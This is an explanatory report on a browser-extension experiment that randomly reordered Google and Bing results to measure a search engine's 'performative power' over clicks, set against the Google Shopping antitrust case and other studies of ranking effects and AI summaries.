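# Measuring how far a search engine can steer clicks: the Powermeter experiment of Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt

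## The antitrust question and the theory of performative power

Powermeter is a browser extension with which three researchers measured, between September 2023 and January 2024, how far a search engine can steer people's clicks by rearranging its results page. They wanted to know whether people click the first result because it is the best one or because it is first. If the ranking only anticipates what people want, people would click the same websites in any order. If position itself draws clicks, whoever sets the order partly decides which websites get traffic, and some businesses depend on that traffic. Changing the order at random can separate the two explanations, which ordinary click records cannot do because a search engine puts what it expects people to want at the top.

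Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) reported the results in *An engine not a camera*. Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt are computer scientists at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. Gabriele Carovano worked at the Italian Competition Authority but wrote in a personal capacity, according to a disclaimer in the paper. The title comes from Donald MacKenzie's book *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), which argued that modern theories of finance changed the markets they described. MacKenzie borrowed from Milton Friedman the contrast between an engine and a camera that reproduces facts. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues apply the contrast to search, where a ranking shows what is available and also directs what people consume.

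### The conduct in Google Shopping

The experiment is based on a European antitrust case about comparison shopping services. These services collect and compare the offers of online shops, and they depend heavily on search engines for visitors. Google has run one in Europe since 2004, first as Froogle and later as Google Shopping. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google for favouring its own service over rivals, a decision that the EU courts largely upheld. Lawyers call it self-preferencing when a platform gives its own service better ranking or display than rival services.

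The conduct had two parts, which the Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Google and Alphabet v Commission (Google Shopping)* (2024), set side by side:

- **Demotion of rivals.** Rival services could appear only as generic results, the ordinary unpaid links that the search engine ranks. They never had pictures or other rich formatting, and Google's "adjustment" algorithms, one of them named Panda, were prone to push them down.
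- **Prominence for Google's own service.** Google showed its own product offers in eye-catching boxes, and the adjustment algorithms did not apply to them.

According to the European Commission's press release on the decision, *Antitrust* (2017), even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average only on page four of the results. The Commission objected that Google applied different rules to itself and its competitors. It did not object to Google's relevance criteria as such, or to the promotion of useful shopping results.

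The two parts of the conduct also belong together legally. Google disputed the effect on traffic with arguments about the boxes alone. The General Court of the European Union rejected those arguments because they left out the poor placement of rivals among the generic results (*The General Court largely dismisses Google's action*, 2021). An experiment that only moved links, or only added boxes, would therefore capture just one part of the conduct.

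The European Commission, too, had to address whether users click the top result because it is the best or because it is first. It reported that the top generic result receives about 35% of all clicks on generic results, and the first result on page two about 1%. A very good ranking could produce the same pattern, so the Commission also cited evidence that moving the first result to third place cuts its clicks by about half, which relevance cannot explain. Google challenged the methods on appeal, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe the data analysis at the centre of the case as ad hoc. They wanted a defined quantity that an authority could estimate by experiment.

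### Market shares and prices as measures of power

Competition authorities have older measures of power, such as the Lerner index, which captures how far a firm can raise its price above marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit). People pay no money to search on Google, and websites pay none to appear among the generic results, so the relationship at issue in Google Shopping has no price to compare with a cost. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, also quote the economist Jacques Crémer's remark that "We have lost the competitive benchmark" and say that nobody knows what a digital platform would look like under perfect competition.

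Market share has different weaknesses. It is a fair proxy for power where customers stay when terms get worse, but opening an account on a platform is usually quick and free, and counting accounts gives dormant users the same weight as daily ones. Market share also depends on how the authority defines the market. Google argued that merchant platforms competed with comparison shopping services, and the General Court had to rule on whether they belonged in the same market. Neither shares nor prices capture habits that favour incumbents, such as staying with one service or choosing whatever the page promotes.

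This criticism has limits, since market shares worked well enough to establish that Google was dominant in general search. Its shares exceeded 90% in most countries of the European Economic Area, and Google did not contest its dominance before the General Court. But market share doesn't measure how many clicks a change in ranking diverts. If everyone read the whole page and chose results on their merits, even a search engine used by everyone in Europe could not steer clicks through its ranking.

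### Performative prediction

The alternative comes from machine learning. A prediction is performative when it changes the thing it predicts. The economist Oskar Morgenstern objected to economic forecasting in 1928, arguing that a forecast with enough authority changes the economy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give two more examples. A video platform that predicts a visitor will like a clip displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A navigation service that predicts a clear road sends drivers there, which adds traffic.

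Standard machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed source, whatever model a firm deploys. Performative prediction, a framework that Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, lets the data depend on the model. A firm can then predict well either by learning, which means fitting its model to people as they are, or by steering, which means moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable. Steering works only if enough people respond to the prediction, as when millions of drivers follow a traffic forecast and so change the traffic. Hardt and colleagues based their definition of performative power on the idea that the strength of this effect measures the predictor's power. They also proved that a firm's possible gain from steering is at most a fixed multiple of its performative power, so a firm with no performative power can do no better than learn.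 They compare such a firm to one that has to take the market price as given.

### The definition

Performative power is the largest average change in people's outcomes that a platform could cause by switching from its current algorithm to one of a stated set of alternatives. In the notation that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use for search, with a single number as the outcome, it reads:

PP = sup over a in A of [ (1/|Q|) · Σ E |z₀(q) − zₐ(q)| ], where the sum runs over all q in Q.

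- **a₀** is the current action, here the arrangement that Google produces today. An arrangement is the order and display of everything on the results page, including generic results, ads and boxes.
- **A** is the set of alternative actions, and **a** is any one of them.
- **Q** is the population, and |Q| is its size. Its members here are search queries, so someone who searches fifty times counts fifty times.
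- **z** is the outcome of interest. z₀(q) is the outcome of query q under the current arrangement and zₐ(q) its outcome under the alternative. Only one of the two ever happens.
- **E** is an average over chance, because the same query need not end in the same click every time.
- **sup**, the supremum, is the smallest number that none of the averages exceeds. With a finite list of alternatives it is simply the largest of them.

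To compute performative power, one would measure how much each alternative changes the outcome for each query, ignoring the direction of the change, and average over all queries. The highest average among the alternatives is the performative power. The calculation needs no price or market boundary. Even if an authority overlooked a competitor, people's readiness to switch to that competitor would still show in their behaviour.

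Measured performative power depends on the set of alternatives A and the outcome z, and the formula specifies neither. If A included a blank page, any search engine would have enormous power over clicks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore admit only modest rearrangements, each a weaker version of what Google did to its rivals. They treat the conduct as a single update to the algorithm, which is a simplification, since Google introduced it country by country between 2008 and 2013. Whether the measure is relevant to harm depends on the choice of z. Hardt and colleagues see high performative power as a sign that a market deserves a closer look, and hold that a finding of harm needs further argument.

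### How the measure behaves in a model market

Before anyone measured performative power on a live platform, Hardt and colleagues checked whether it behaved as an economist would expect. In their model, a firm accepts or rejects participants by a known rule, and participants can spend effort or money to change their features and pass. For example, a video maker might change the length or description of clips to suit a recommendation system. Participants make the change only if the advantage of acceptance over their next best option at least makes up for the effort or expense. Performative power is how far, on average, the firm can make participants change their features.

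A monopolist has the most power in this model, because participants with nowhere else to go will bear costs up to the full value of the service to keep it. Outside options limit this power to at most 2 · L · Δγ, where Δγ is the surplus that the service offers over the next best option and L converts a participant's cost into distance moved. Even a monopolist has no power if this surplus is zero. Personalization increases the firm's power, because a rule tailored to each person can push everyone to the limit of what they will bear, while a single threshold affects mainly the people close to it.

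When two firms offer services that are perfect substitutes, each has zero performative power in equilibrium. Competition has already driven both to the most lenient rule they can use without making a loss, and the model excludes loss-making rules, so neither can become more lenient. If one becomes stricter, its participants all leave for the other firm, whose rule they had already adapted to, so nobody adapts any further. The same pattern appears in Bertrand competition, where two sellers of an identical good are enough to push the price down to cost.

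These results check the definition and are not evidence about real platforms. The result of zero power depends on participants switching at once to whichever firm treats them better. The Commission found that few people used more than one general search engine, so a second engine of equal quality would not by itself reduce Google's power to zero.

### From click rates to a lower bound

The definition of performative power compares two outcomes of the same query, but each query gets only one arrangement, so performative power cannot be observed directly. An experiment can estimate a difference between averages by using one arrangement for one random group of queries and another for a second group.

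Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call this difference the performativity gap. A result's click-through rate is its share of recorded clicks, and the gap is that rate under the alternative arrangement minus the rate under the current one, in percentage points. Each result keeps the label of its original rank, so c₁ is always the result the search engine put first, even if the experiment moves it. If c₁ gets 40% of clicks in first place and 30% in second, the gap is −10 points.

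Algorithmic distortion (β) expresses the same loss as a fraction of the clicks the result would otherwise get. In the example, β is 10/40, or 0.25. A loss of 10 points from a click rate of 20% would give a β of 0.5 and hurt the website much more.

A short theorem links the gap to performative power. If the outcome is 1 when the click lands on c₁ and 0 otherwise, performative power is at least as large as the size of the gap for any alternative in the set. The proof uses the fact that the absolute value of an average cannot exceed the average of the absolute values, because positive and negative numbers partly cancel in the plain average. It applies this fact twice, first to the chance variation within a single query and then across all the queries. Performative power averages the changes without their signs, so it is at least as large as the size of the gap, which averages them with their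 signs. Since the supremum is at least as large as the value for any one alternative, testing a single rearrangement is enough for a lower bound.

Two queries show how loose the bound can be. Say there is one alternative arrangement, which swaps the top two results.

| | Click on c₁, current arrangement | Click on c₁, after the swap | Change | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
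| Query 2 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The person who enters the first query clicks whichever result is on top, while the person who enters the second distrusts the top result and clicks the next one. The swap changes what both of them click, so performative power is 1, the highest value possible here. But the click rate of c₁ is 50% before and after, so the gap is 0, and an experimenter who saw only click rates would find no effect. Real searchers who avoid the top result are presumably rare. If demoting a result reduces its clicks on some queries and doesn't increase them on others, the changes don't cancel across queries and the bound is much tighter.

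The theorem as printed mistakenly omits an absolute value, so its lower bound on performative power is the largest signed gap. The proof, in the appendix of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, keeps the absolute value through the second-to-last line and drops it in the last. Hardt and colleagues include the absolute value in their definition of the position effect in the 2022 paper, whose theorem this one generalizes.

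The omission matters because a result that moves down loses clicks, so the measured gaps for demotions are negative. Swapping the first two results on Google, for example, gave a gap of −0.19. Read literally, the theorem guarantees only that performative power, which can never be negative, is greater than some negative number. It would also pick out the mildest demotion on the list, whose gap is closest to zero. With the absolute value restored, the same measurement shows that performative power is at least 0.19.

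The printed definition of distortion has the same fault. It sets β to the smallest positive number for which the gap is at most β times the original click rate. When the gap is negative, every positive number meets this condition, so there is no smallest one. The reported figures use the sensible reading, in which β is the size of the loss divided by the original click rate, so the error affects the formulas but not the estimates.

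## How the browser-extension experiment worked

Only Google can change Google's ranking, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues changed the page after Google had delivered it, inside each participant's own browser.

### One search, step by step

When a participant with Powermeter installed in the Chrome browser enters a query, the extension works as follows:

1. It recognizes the search from the web address in the current tab.
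2. It hides the page before any results appear.
3. It reads the page's code and finds the generic results, ads and shopping boxes by their labels in that code.
4. It draws one of the experimental groups at random.
5. It swaps or hides elements as the group requires, and then shows the page.
6. When the participant clicks something, it sends a record of the click to a server at the researchers' institute.

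The changes usually take about 40 milliseconds, far less than the delay people notice. Without the hiding step, someone with a slow connection might see the results in their original order and then watch them change places.

Powermeter keeps a participant in the same group whenever they repeat a query. It computes a hash, a code that is always the same for the same input, from the participant's ID and the query, and the browser stores it with the assigned group. When the participant repeats the query, the extension uses the hash to look up the stored group. If the extension drew a new group at random each time the page loaded, someone who clicked a result, went back and reloaded the page could see a different order, which would reveal the experiment and mix two arrangements in one search.

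### The arrangements

| Arrangement | Change to the page |
|---|---|
| Control | None |
| Swap 1-2 | First and second generic results trade places |
| Swap 1-3 | First and third generic results trade places |
| Swap 2-3 | Second and third generic results trade places |
| Hide ads and boxes | Ads at the top and shopping boxes disappear |
| Hide ads and boxes, swap 1-2 | Both changes together |
| Hide boxes | Only the shopping boxes disappear |

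The researchers kept the changes small partly so that participants would not notice them, and feedback from a first test round gave no sign that anyone did. On Bing they used only the control and swap 1-2, for two reasons. Few participants searched there, so more groups would have left too few clicks in each. An earlier Bing test in the Commission's investigation had also ended after a week because users were sensitive to worse results.

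Powermeter only hides or reorders what is already on the page, so the effect of adding a shopping box is estimated by comparing clicks with the box hidden and with it shown. If the first result gets 50% of clicks with the box hidden and 40% with it shown, adding the box lowers its share by a fifth, a distortion of 0.2. This method gives estimates only for pages where Google already shows a box, which were 3.2% of the recorded events. Google may have left the box off other pages because it expected little interest.

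The experiment can also estimate the effect of demotion and boxes together, because four of the arrangements form a grid:

| | Original order | Top two results swapped |
|---|---|---|
| **Ads and boxes shown** | Control | Swap 1-2 |
| **Ads and boxes hidden** | Hide ads and boxes | Hide ads and boxes, swap 1-2 |

The combined effect is the difference between the bottom left cell and the top right one. Google delivered neither of these pages, but comparing them shows what happens when a result loses its place and gains competition from ads and boxes at the same time. No group hid only the boxes and also swapped results, so the grid lacks a cell for boxes alone. The experiment can still estimate the joint effect of a box and a demotion, but it can't determine whether a box makes the demotion reduce clicks by more or less.

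### Participants and data

The researchers recruited 85 people personally or by email and collected their clicks over five months. They kept the extension out of the Chrome Web Store's public listings so that everyone who installed it would first read about the study on the project website. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems also tells users on its *Powermeter* page in the store that the extension makes "small random modifications" to search results. Participants therefore had reason to suspect that the first result was not always the one the search engine had ranked first. If this made them a little warier of the first result than other people are, the experiment understates the effect of position.

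The extension recorded 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning. Google accounted for 98.9% of the clicks. Bing contributed only about 600 searches, and the researchers advise caution about the Bing results.

Cleaning removed two kinds of click. The first was every click from a participant's first four days, when people might behave differently because they know they are being observed. This precaution came from *Reactivity in measuring sensitive online behavior* (Keusch, Bach and Cernat, 2023), and it helps only if the awareness fades. *How We Browse*, by Lut, Wang and colleagues, tracked 31 people with a browser extension for two weeks and found no significant change between the first week and the second. The paper notes that this could mean observation had no effect or that participants stayed aware of it throughout. In either case, awareness is a modest threat to Powermeter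 because it applies to all arrangements alike, so it can make a difference between them larger or smaller but can't create one.

The other kind was clicks on pages where the extension could not reliably identify the elements. The extension can't swap a second result it can't find, so the page stays unchanged. Keeping such pages would have given the control group unusual layouts that the other groups lacked.

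Each record contained the participant's random ID, the experimental group, the type and position of the clicked element, and the results page number. It also included how many results the page had, whether it contained ads or boxes, where specialized results appeared, and how many candidate results the search engine reported. The extension did not store queries or the websites people visited, because the researchers wanted to protect privacy and to show that useful measurements don't require invasive data collection. The only demographic data came from an optional form that asked for age group and search language.

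The study went through an internal approval procedure, and the requirement for ethics-board approval was waived. The researchers collected data on a "need to know" principle, never meant to publish it, and did not release it. Anyone can inspect the extension's code, but outsiders cannot recompute the results without the data.

### What randomization settles, and what it assumes

The random draw separates the effect of position from that of relevance. On average, the control group and the swap 1-2 group contain the same mix of people and queries, and the first result is better than the second by the same margin in both. Apart from chance, any difference in the first result's click rate must therefore come from the arrangement. The researchers also don't need a theory of why position matters, because the measured clicks already include the effects of trust in Google, eye-catching pictures and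 the habit of reading from the top.

Each participant sees many arrangements, so the estimate needs a further assumption, which the researchers state and call independence across queries. It means that what a person does on one results page must not depend on which arrangements that person got on other pages. If several disappointing first results led someone to read further down every page, that person's control pages would no longer show normal behaviour, and the measured gap would probably shrink. Small, unnoticed changes make this less likely, but the researchers report no direct test, such as comparing control pages that follow a swap with those that follow another control page.

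The description of the random draw gives no probabilities, so it is unclear how often results were swapped. If all seven groups on Google were equally likely, four searches in seven would have had reordered results. Even the clicks on control pages would then have come from people who had been using a slightly worse ranking for months.

Even if independence holds exactly, the design has another limit. Performative power concerns a platform that switches its algorithm, so that people see the new arrangement every time. Powermeter measures how people respond to a changed page when the other pages they see are arranged differently. People may respond differently once a change lasts, as Google's own researchers found with search ads.

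Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how they separated the two responses. One group of users got a changed ad system continuously, typically for about three months. Another group got the same change, but Google picked its members anew each day from people who otherwise saw the normal system. Both groups saw the same system on any given day, so any difference in their clicking had to come from what they had seen before. The continuously exposed users' willingness to click ads rose or fell over time and gradually settled at a new level. In the underlying paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), they traced this shift to the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked.

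Powermeter is closer to the daily draw, since it assigns a new group for each new query. If a search engine permanently made its first result worse, people might learn to trust it less, and the effect of position would shrink. But people who never see a demoted website have little chance of learning that it is missing, so permanently demoting one kind of site might go unnoticed for years. The experiment can't show which would happen.

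Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen later ran an extension experiment with fixed groups to study AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its results. They write in ProMarket that they assigned each user either to normal Google Search or to a version without the summaries, and observed them for two weeks. The trade publication PPC Land reports a sample of 1,065 desktop users, more than twelve times the size of Powermeter's. Two weeks is much shorter than Google's three months, but users could form habits because they stayed in the same group.

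### Whose searches, and which ones

The researchers describe their participants as a convenience sample, meaning people they could easily reach. They leave to future work how far the numbers apply to other searchers, though they expect the qualitative findings to hold. They suggest reweighting the clicks so that the sample resembles a target population. Age and language are the only participant traits on record, so reweighting could correct for too many young participants but not, for example, for too many academics. The sample also leaves out searches on phones, where Chrome did not support extensions and a smaller screen shows fewer results at once.

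The experiment averages over all kinds of query, which has the advantage that participants searched for what they wanted, not what an experimenter assigned. But the average mixes very different searches. Someone who types the name of their bank will probably click the bank's website even if it appears second, while someone comparing washing machines may click whatever comes first. The Google Shopping case concerned product searches like the latter. Because the extension stored no queries, nobody can pick out these searches afterwards or check whether a demoted result was a comparison shopping service. The closest substitute is to count only clicks on pages with a shopping box, which leaves roughly 1,500 of the cleaned clicks, or about 200 per arrangement if the groups were equally likely.

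### Searches that end without a click

Powermeter sends a record only when someone clicks. A search without a click leaves no record, and a search with two clicks may leave two. The researchers describe their data both as about 57,000 queries and as 56,971 clicks, although queries and clicks are not the same, and they do not discuss this as a limitation.

The missing searches could be most of the total. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Participants clicked a result link on 15% of visits to Google results pages without an AI Overview and on 8% of visits to pages with one. The 15% figure is the better comparison because Google introduced AI Overviews after Powermeter's data collection ended. It may be somewhat too low, because the researchers inferred clicks by checking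 whether the next page visited appeared in results they collected later, in April.

An invented example shows what can go wrong:

| | Searches | Searches with a click | Clicks on the first result | Share of clicks | Share of searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 100 | 50 | 20 | 40% | 20% |
| Swap 1-2 | 100 | 40 | 12 | 30% | 12% |

Here some people give up when the best result moves down. The website loses 8 of its 20 visitors, a distortion of 0.4, but a record of clicks alone gives only 0.25. Such a record could also overstate the distortion if a worse order made people click several results in one search. Both errors arise because the number of clicks per search can depend on the arrangement, even though randomization makes the groups of searches comparable.

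If the arrangement does not affect the chance of a click, the distortion is correct, but the gap in percentage points depends on whether it is measured among clicks or among all searches. If half of all searches ended in one click, a gap of 10 points among clicks would be 5 points among searches. The lower bound on performative power therefore applies to searches that lead to a click, and is smaller for searches as a whole.

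### How wide the error bars should be

The researchers calculated their error bars with a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the experiment. It draws records at random from the data, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. The spread of the results over 200 such draws indicates the margin of error. The researchers do not say whether they drew single clicks or whole people, which matters because the average participant supplied about 540 clicks. Drawing clicks shows how much the result might vary if the same 85 people had made other searches. Anyone who wants to generalize needs to know how much it might vary with 85 other people, which requires drawing people.

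Bakshy and Eckles (2013), in *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, tested how badly the first method can fail. They divided Facebook users into groups that received identical treatment, so any significant difference between the groups was a false alarm. When they resampled single observations, two weeks of search data could produce false alarms nearly half the time instead of the correct 5%.

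Powermeter is safer than that, because the same people appear under every arrangement. Someone who likes first results raises the first position's click rate in every group, so most of that effect cancels when one group's rate is subtracted from another's. Differences in how strongly people react to a swap still affect the comparison. Bakshy and Eckles simulated a similar problem with ads that appeared in both groups but responded differently to the treatment. In one moderate case, 95% intervals that ignored this variation contained the true value only 87.5% of the time.

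A rough calculation suggests how much the resampling method matters. With equal groups of about 6,400 Google clicks, resampling by click would give the gap for swap 1-2 a standard error (its typical chance error) of about 0.8 points. If people's individual gaps had a standard deviation of 15 points, resampling by person would raise this to about 1.8 points, and higher still if a few heavy searchers supplied many of the clicks. The 19-point loss for the first result would still be far too large to attribute to chance. Comparisons on pages with shopping boxes are much less certain, because 200 clicks per arrangement give a standard error of around 4.5 points even before accounting for differences between people.

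## What the experiment found, beside other studies of ranking

When Powermeter moved Google's first result down by a single place, the result's click rate fell from 43% to 24%. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues report these effects for the swaps they tested:

| Search engine | Result moved | Performativity gap | Distortion (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | First to second | −0.19 | 0.44 |
| Google | First to third | −0.27 | 0.63 |
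| Google | Second to third | −0.06 | 0.39 |
| Bing | First to second | −0.26 | 0.53 |

The paper's introduction puts the one-place loss on Google at 42%, but the click rates in its results section work out at 44%.

The largest gap on Google gives a lower bound on performative power of 0.27. Among searches that lead to a click, Google could change whether its first result gets that click at least 27% of the time by swapping it with the third. The figure is an estimate from this sample. With a rough standard error of 1.8 points, which allows for differences between people, a cautious bound would be about 0.23. The loss of clicks is in line with the Commission's own evidence on two-place demotions, which came from different users.

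The second result lost only 6 percentage points because it started with about 15% of clicks. Its relative loss was close to the first result's.

The loss looks about 7 points larger on Bing than on Google. The researchers suggest this is because Bing shows more ads and specialized results, which put more distance between the links. But the difference could be due to chance, because the Bing estimate comes from only about 600 searches split between two groups and has a standard error of roughly 4 points.

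### Position and relevance

Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average, even if the search engine had originally ranked it second or third. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore call all the tested rankings close to "performatively stable", a term Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use for a model that looks optimal on the data its own use produces. If Google had used one of the swapped orders and checked it against the resulting clicks, that order would mostly have looked optimal too.

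Relevance still affected clicks. Google's original first result got more clicks in the top position than the second or third result did when Powermeter moved either one there. When Powermeter moved the third result to the top, the second result also got more clicks, although its position hadn't changed, presumably because fewer people were satisfied with the result above it.

The click rates allow a rough split between the effects of position and relevance. In the original order, the first result had a click rate of 43% and the second 15%, a difference of about 28 points. Moving the first result into second place lowered its rate by 19 points, so by this estimate position accounts for about two thirds of the difference. The other 9 points remained partly because the result was more relevant and partly because it now had a weaker result above it. If we had only ordinary click records and attributed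 the whole difference to position, we would have predicted a 65% loss of clicks from the swap, not 44%.

### Shopping boxes and ads

Shopping boxes received 22.4% of clicks on pages that had them, mostly taken from generic results. Ads received close to 30% where they appeared. Many pages had neither, so the effect on clicks overall was smaller.

On pages with a shopping box, the researchers also estimated how much boxes, ads and demotion together reduce clicks on the first result. The click rates below are calculated from their distortion estimates and the 25-point loss they report for the full combination. Because the rates are rounded, they match the distortions only approximately.

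| Change to the page | First result's click rate before | After | Distortion (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add box | 28% | 21% | 0.23 |
| Add ads and box | 38% | 21% | 0.44 |
| Add box, swap top two results | 28% | 13% | 0.53 |
| Add ads and box, swap top two results | 38% | 13% | 0.66 |

The 0.66 means that the first result lost two thirds of the clicks it would have had on a page without ads or boxes. The loss is 25 percentage points, slightly less than the 27 points lost by moving the first result to third place across all Google searches. Pages with a shopping box made up only 3.2% of the recorded events, so the loss averaged over all events would be less than 1 point. In a case about product searches, however, pages with boxes matter more than the average page.

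The effect of the full combination is far too large to be due to chance, even with only about 1,500 clicks on these pages. But the first result lost only about 6 points when the box alone was added, which is about one and a half standard errors. People clearly click on boxes, but the experiment gives weaker evidence about which results lose those clicks.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues write that demotion and added elements together have a larger effect than either alone. For ads and boxes, the combined effect was still smaller than the sum of the two. The first result lost about 17 points when ads and boxes were added, and slightly more when it was swapped on pages without them. The sum would be at least 34 points, but the combined loss was 25. This is probably because some people who click an ad or a box would also have abandoned the first result after a swap, and the result can lose their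 click only once. If each change independently removed 44% of the clicks, the combined distortion would be 0.69, close to the measured 0.66.

### Searches where position mattered more

The researchers also sorted results pages without ads or boxes into five groups by the approximate number of matches Google displayed above the results. The distortion from swapping the top two results rose with this number. They suspect that when there are many matches, the top results are more alike in quality, so position has more influence on which one people click.

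The experiment doesn't show that the number of candidates caused this pattern, because Powermeter randomized the swap within each group, while the number of candidates depended on what people searched for. A long, specific query may return few candidates and also come from someone who reads the results carefully. The same caution applies to two other comparisons. On pages with ads or boxes, the swap reduced the first result's clicks by fewer percentage points, but by about the same fraction. The fraction tended to be larger when a specialized result stood between the two swapped links.

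Microsoft had earlier run a much larger experiment on Bing, which shows how widely the effect can vary. It moved the top result to third place on randomly chosen searches, excluding those where nearly everyone clicks the same link. In a sample of about 500,000 searches, the top result's click rate fell by an average of 13 percentage points. It fell by 1 point in a group of searches mostly about celebrities, where a box of pictures probably attracted attention anyway, and by 21 points in a group made up mostly of requests for information. The average drop was about half the 27 points that Powermeter found for the same demotion on Google, possibly because Microsoft also counted searches without a click.

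### Hotels in random order

Between November 2012 and June 2013, the travel website Expedia showed some visitors hotels in its normal order and others hotels in random order, a larger change than swapping two results. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, analysed 166,036 of these searches, about a third of them with hotels in random order. In the random lists, a hotel in the top five places was 6.2 percentage points more likely to get a click than a comparable hotel in 21st place or below. Each step down the list reduced the chance of a click by 0.19 percentage points on average.

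Ursu could also follow people after the click, which Powermeter could not. In the random lists, a hotel's position made no measurable difference to whether people booked it once they had clicked on it, so the extra visitors from a high position were about as likely to book as any others. If the same holds for shopping websites, a demoted site loses sales roughly in proportion to its lost visits. Under Expedia's normal ranking, people who clicked on a hotel near the top were more likely to book it than people who clicked on one lower down, so without the random lists, position itself would have seemed to affect booking after a click.

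Ursu also found evidence on Expedia of why position matters. In certain places, such as the fifth, Expedia usually inserted a discounted offer for an unnamed hotel. This pushed the next hotel one place down the page without changing its rank among the hotels. People clicked less on these displaced hotels. Ursu concluded that position affects clicks mainly because looking further down takes effort, not because people believe higher hotels are better. Powermeter can't separate these explanations, and trust in the ranking could matter more on Google than on a hotel site.

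Ursu also expressed the effect of position in dollars, at an average of $2.64 per place. The later journal version of *The Power of Rankings* gives $1.92. Both figures are lower than most earlier estimates, which came from data without random variation. Ursu's data, like Powermeter's, include only searches with at least one click.

### Search ads and observed clicks

Researchers can sometimes separate the effect of position from that of relevance without an experiment. Google orders search ads by a score that combines the advertiser's bid with a rating of the ad's quality. Narayanan and Kalyanam (2015), in *Position Effects in Search Advertising and their Moderators*, compared ads that narrowly won a higher position with ads that narrowly missed it. This method, regression discontinuity, assumes that ads with nearly equal scores differ little except in position. It requires the scores of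 competing advertisers, which they normally keep from each other. The researchers had these scores for four retailers because one had bought the other three, which continued to advertise separately for a time.

*Sridhar Narayanan*, an article for Stanford's business school (Zimmerman, 2015), reports that the top ads got about 20% more clicks than the ads directly below them. An ad that lost the top position would therefore lose about 17% of its clicks, much less than the 44% for generic results in Powermeter. Moving from third to second brought no additional clicks, but moving from seventh to sixth brought 19.5% more. Simple comparisons of click rates had sometimes suggested effects three or four times as large as the real ones.

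An ad's position mattered more for smaller advertisers and for people with little experience of the advertiser. If generic results follow the same pattern, a little-known comparison shopping service would lose a larger fraction of its clicks than the average in the Powermeter experiment, because that average also includes famous websites that people look for by name.

*Google the Gatekeeper* (Gleason, Hu and colleagues, 2023) is the largest of these studies of the other elements on Google's pages, by number of pages. It analysed observed clicks on 477,485 results pages from 1,756 participants, about twenty times as many people as Powermeter had. It covered 12 elements, including shopping ads and featured snippets, which are short answers that Google extracts from websites. Several elements substantially increased clicks to Google's own sites. Others reduced clicks and kept people on the results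 page for longer, an effect that a record of clicks alone can't show. Because Google chooses which searches get each element, Gleason and colleagues had to correct statistically for differences between searches, and their estimates depend on how well that correction worked. Powermeter could instead hide a box at random.

A box can also affect clicks on elements that the search engine hasn't moved. According to *Design of Search Engine Services*, Google's Flight Search box increased clicks on paid ads by more than half and reduced clicks on generic results by about the same number. An authority that counted only clicks on the box would miss this shift from free to paid links.

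### AI summaries

Powermeter's click rates predate Google's AI Overviews. The strongest evidence on these summaries comes from Agarwal and Sen's *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), which compares 374 people whose browser extension hid the summaries with 396 who used Google as normal. Google produced a summary for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search when they saw the summary and 0.61 when it was hidden. The summary therefore reduced clicks by 38%, or by 39.8% in later results described in ProMarket. The share of searches without a click to an outside website rose from 54% without the summary to 72% with it.

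On searches for which Google produced no summary, the two groups clicked about equally often, which supports the conclusion that the summaries caused the difference. The two groups also made about the same number of searches, so the websites did not recover their lost visits through additional searches.

The first generic result got 0.12 clicks per search when a summary appeared at the top of the page, compared with 0.23 when the extension hid the summary. That is a distortion of 0.48, slightly more than a one-place demotion caused in Powermeter. The results below it lost at least as large a fraction of their clicks. Summaries further down the page had no measurable effect, but Agarwal and Sen point out that Google chooses where to put each summary. The searches with lower summaries may have been of a different kind.

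Powermeter's way of counting would have missed most of this loss. With a summary at the top, the first result received half as many visitors, but clicks on other links fell by about the same proportion, so its share of clicks to outside websites stayed at about 38%. To measure the effect of AI summaries on websites, an authority would also have to record searches without clicks.

In observational browsing data from Chapekis and colleagues, people also clicked a result about half as often on pages with a summary as on pages without one, though part of that difference could reflect the kinds of question that lead Google to write a summary. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites a SparkToro analysis in which as many as 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a public website.

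If fewer searches lead to a click, a demoted result loses fewer visits per search than in 2023, even if the distortion is unchanged. The distortion could also have changed in either direction. People who still click below a summary might compare sources more carefully, which would weaken the effect of position, or they might have less patience for scrolling past the summary, which would strengthen it. Agarwal and Sen did not reorder the results below the summaries, so their experiment can't show whether the distortion changed.

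Fewer clicks do not necessarily mean searchers are worse off. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) notes that people can find their answer on the results page without clicking, or click and be disappointed. In Agarwal and Sen's closing survey, people with and without the summaries were equally satisfied with Google and found information equally easily, even though the summaries reduced visits to websites.

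### Why the numbers are not interchangeable

In all of these settings, position or prominence changed what people clicked, even after researchers had separated it from relevance. Expedia's random lists and the near-ties between ads also showed that ordinary click data exaggerate the effect of position, as the rough calculation from Powermeter's click rates suggests for Google. The size of the effect depends on what the researchers changed and what they counted:

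| Study | Change | Effect on clicks | Counted among |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mendler-Dünner and colleagues | First generic result moves to second place | −44% | Recorded clicks |
| Ursu | Hotel moves down one place | −0.19 points on average | Hotels shown in searches with a click |
| Narayanan and Kalyanam | Top ad moves down one place | About −17% | Appearances of the ad |
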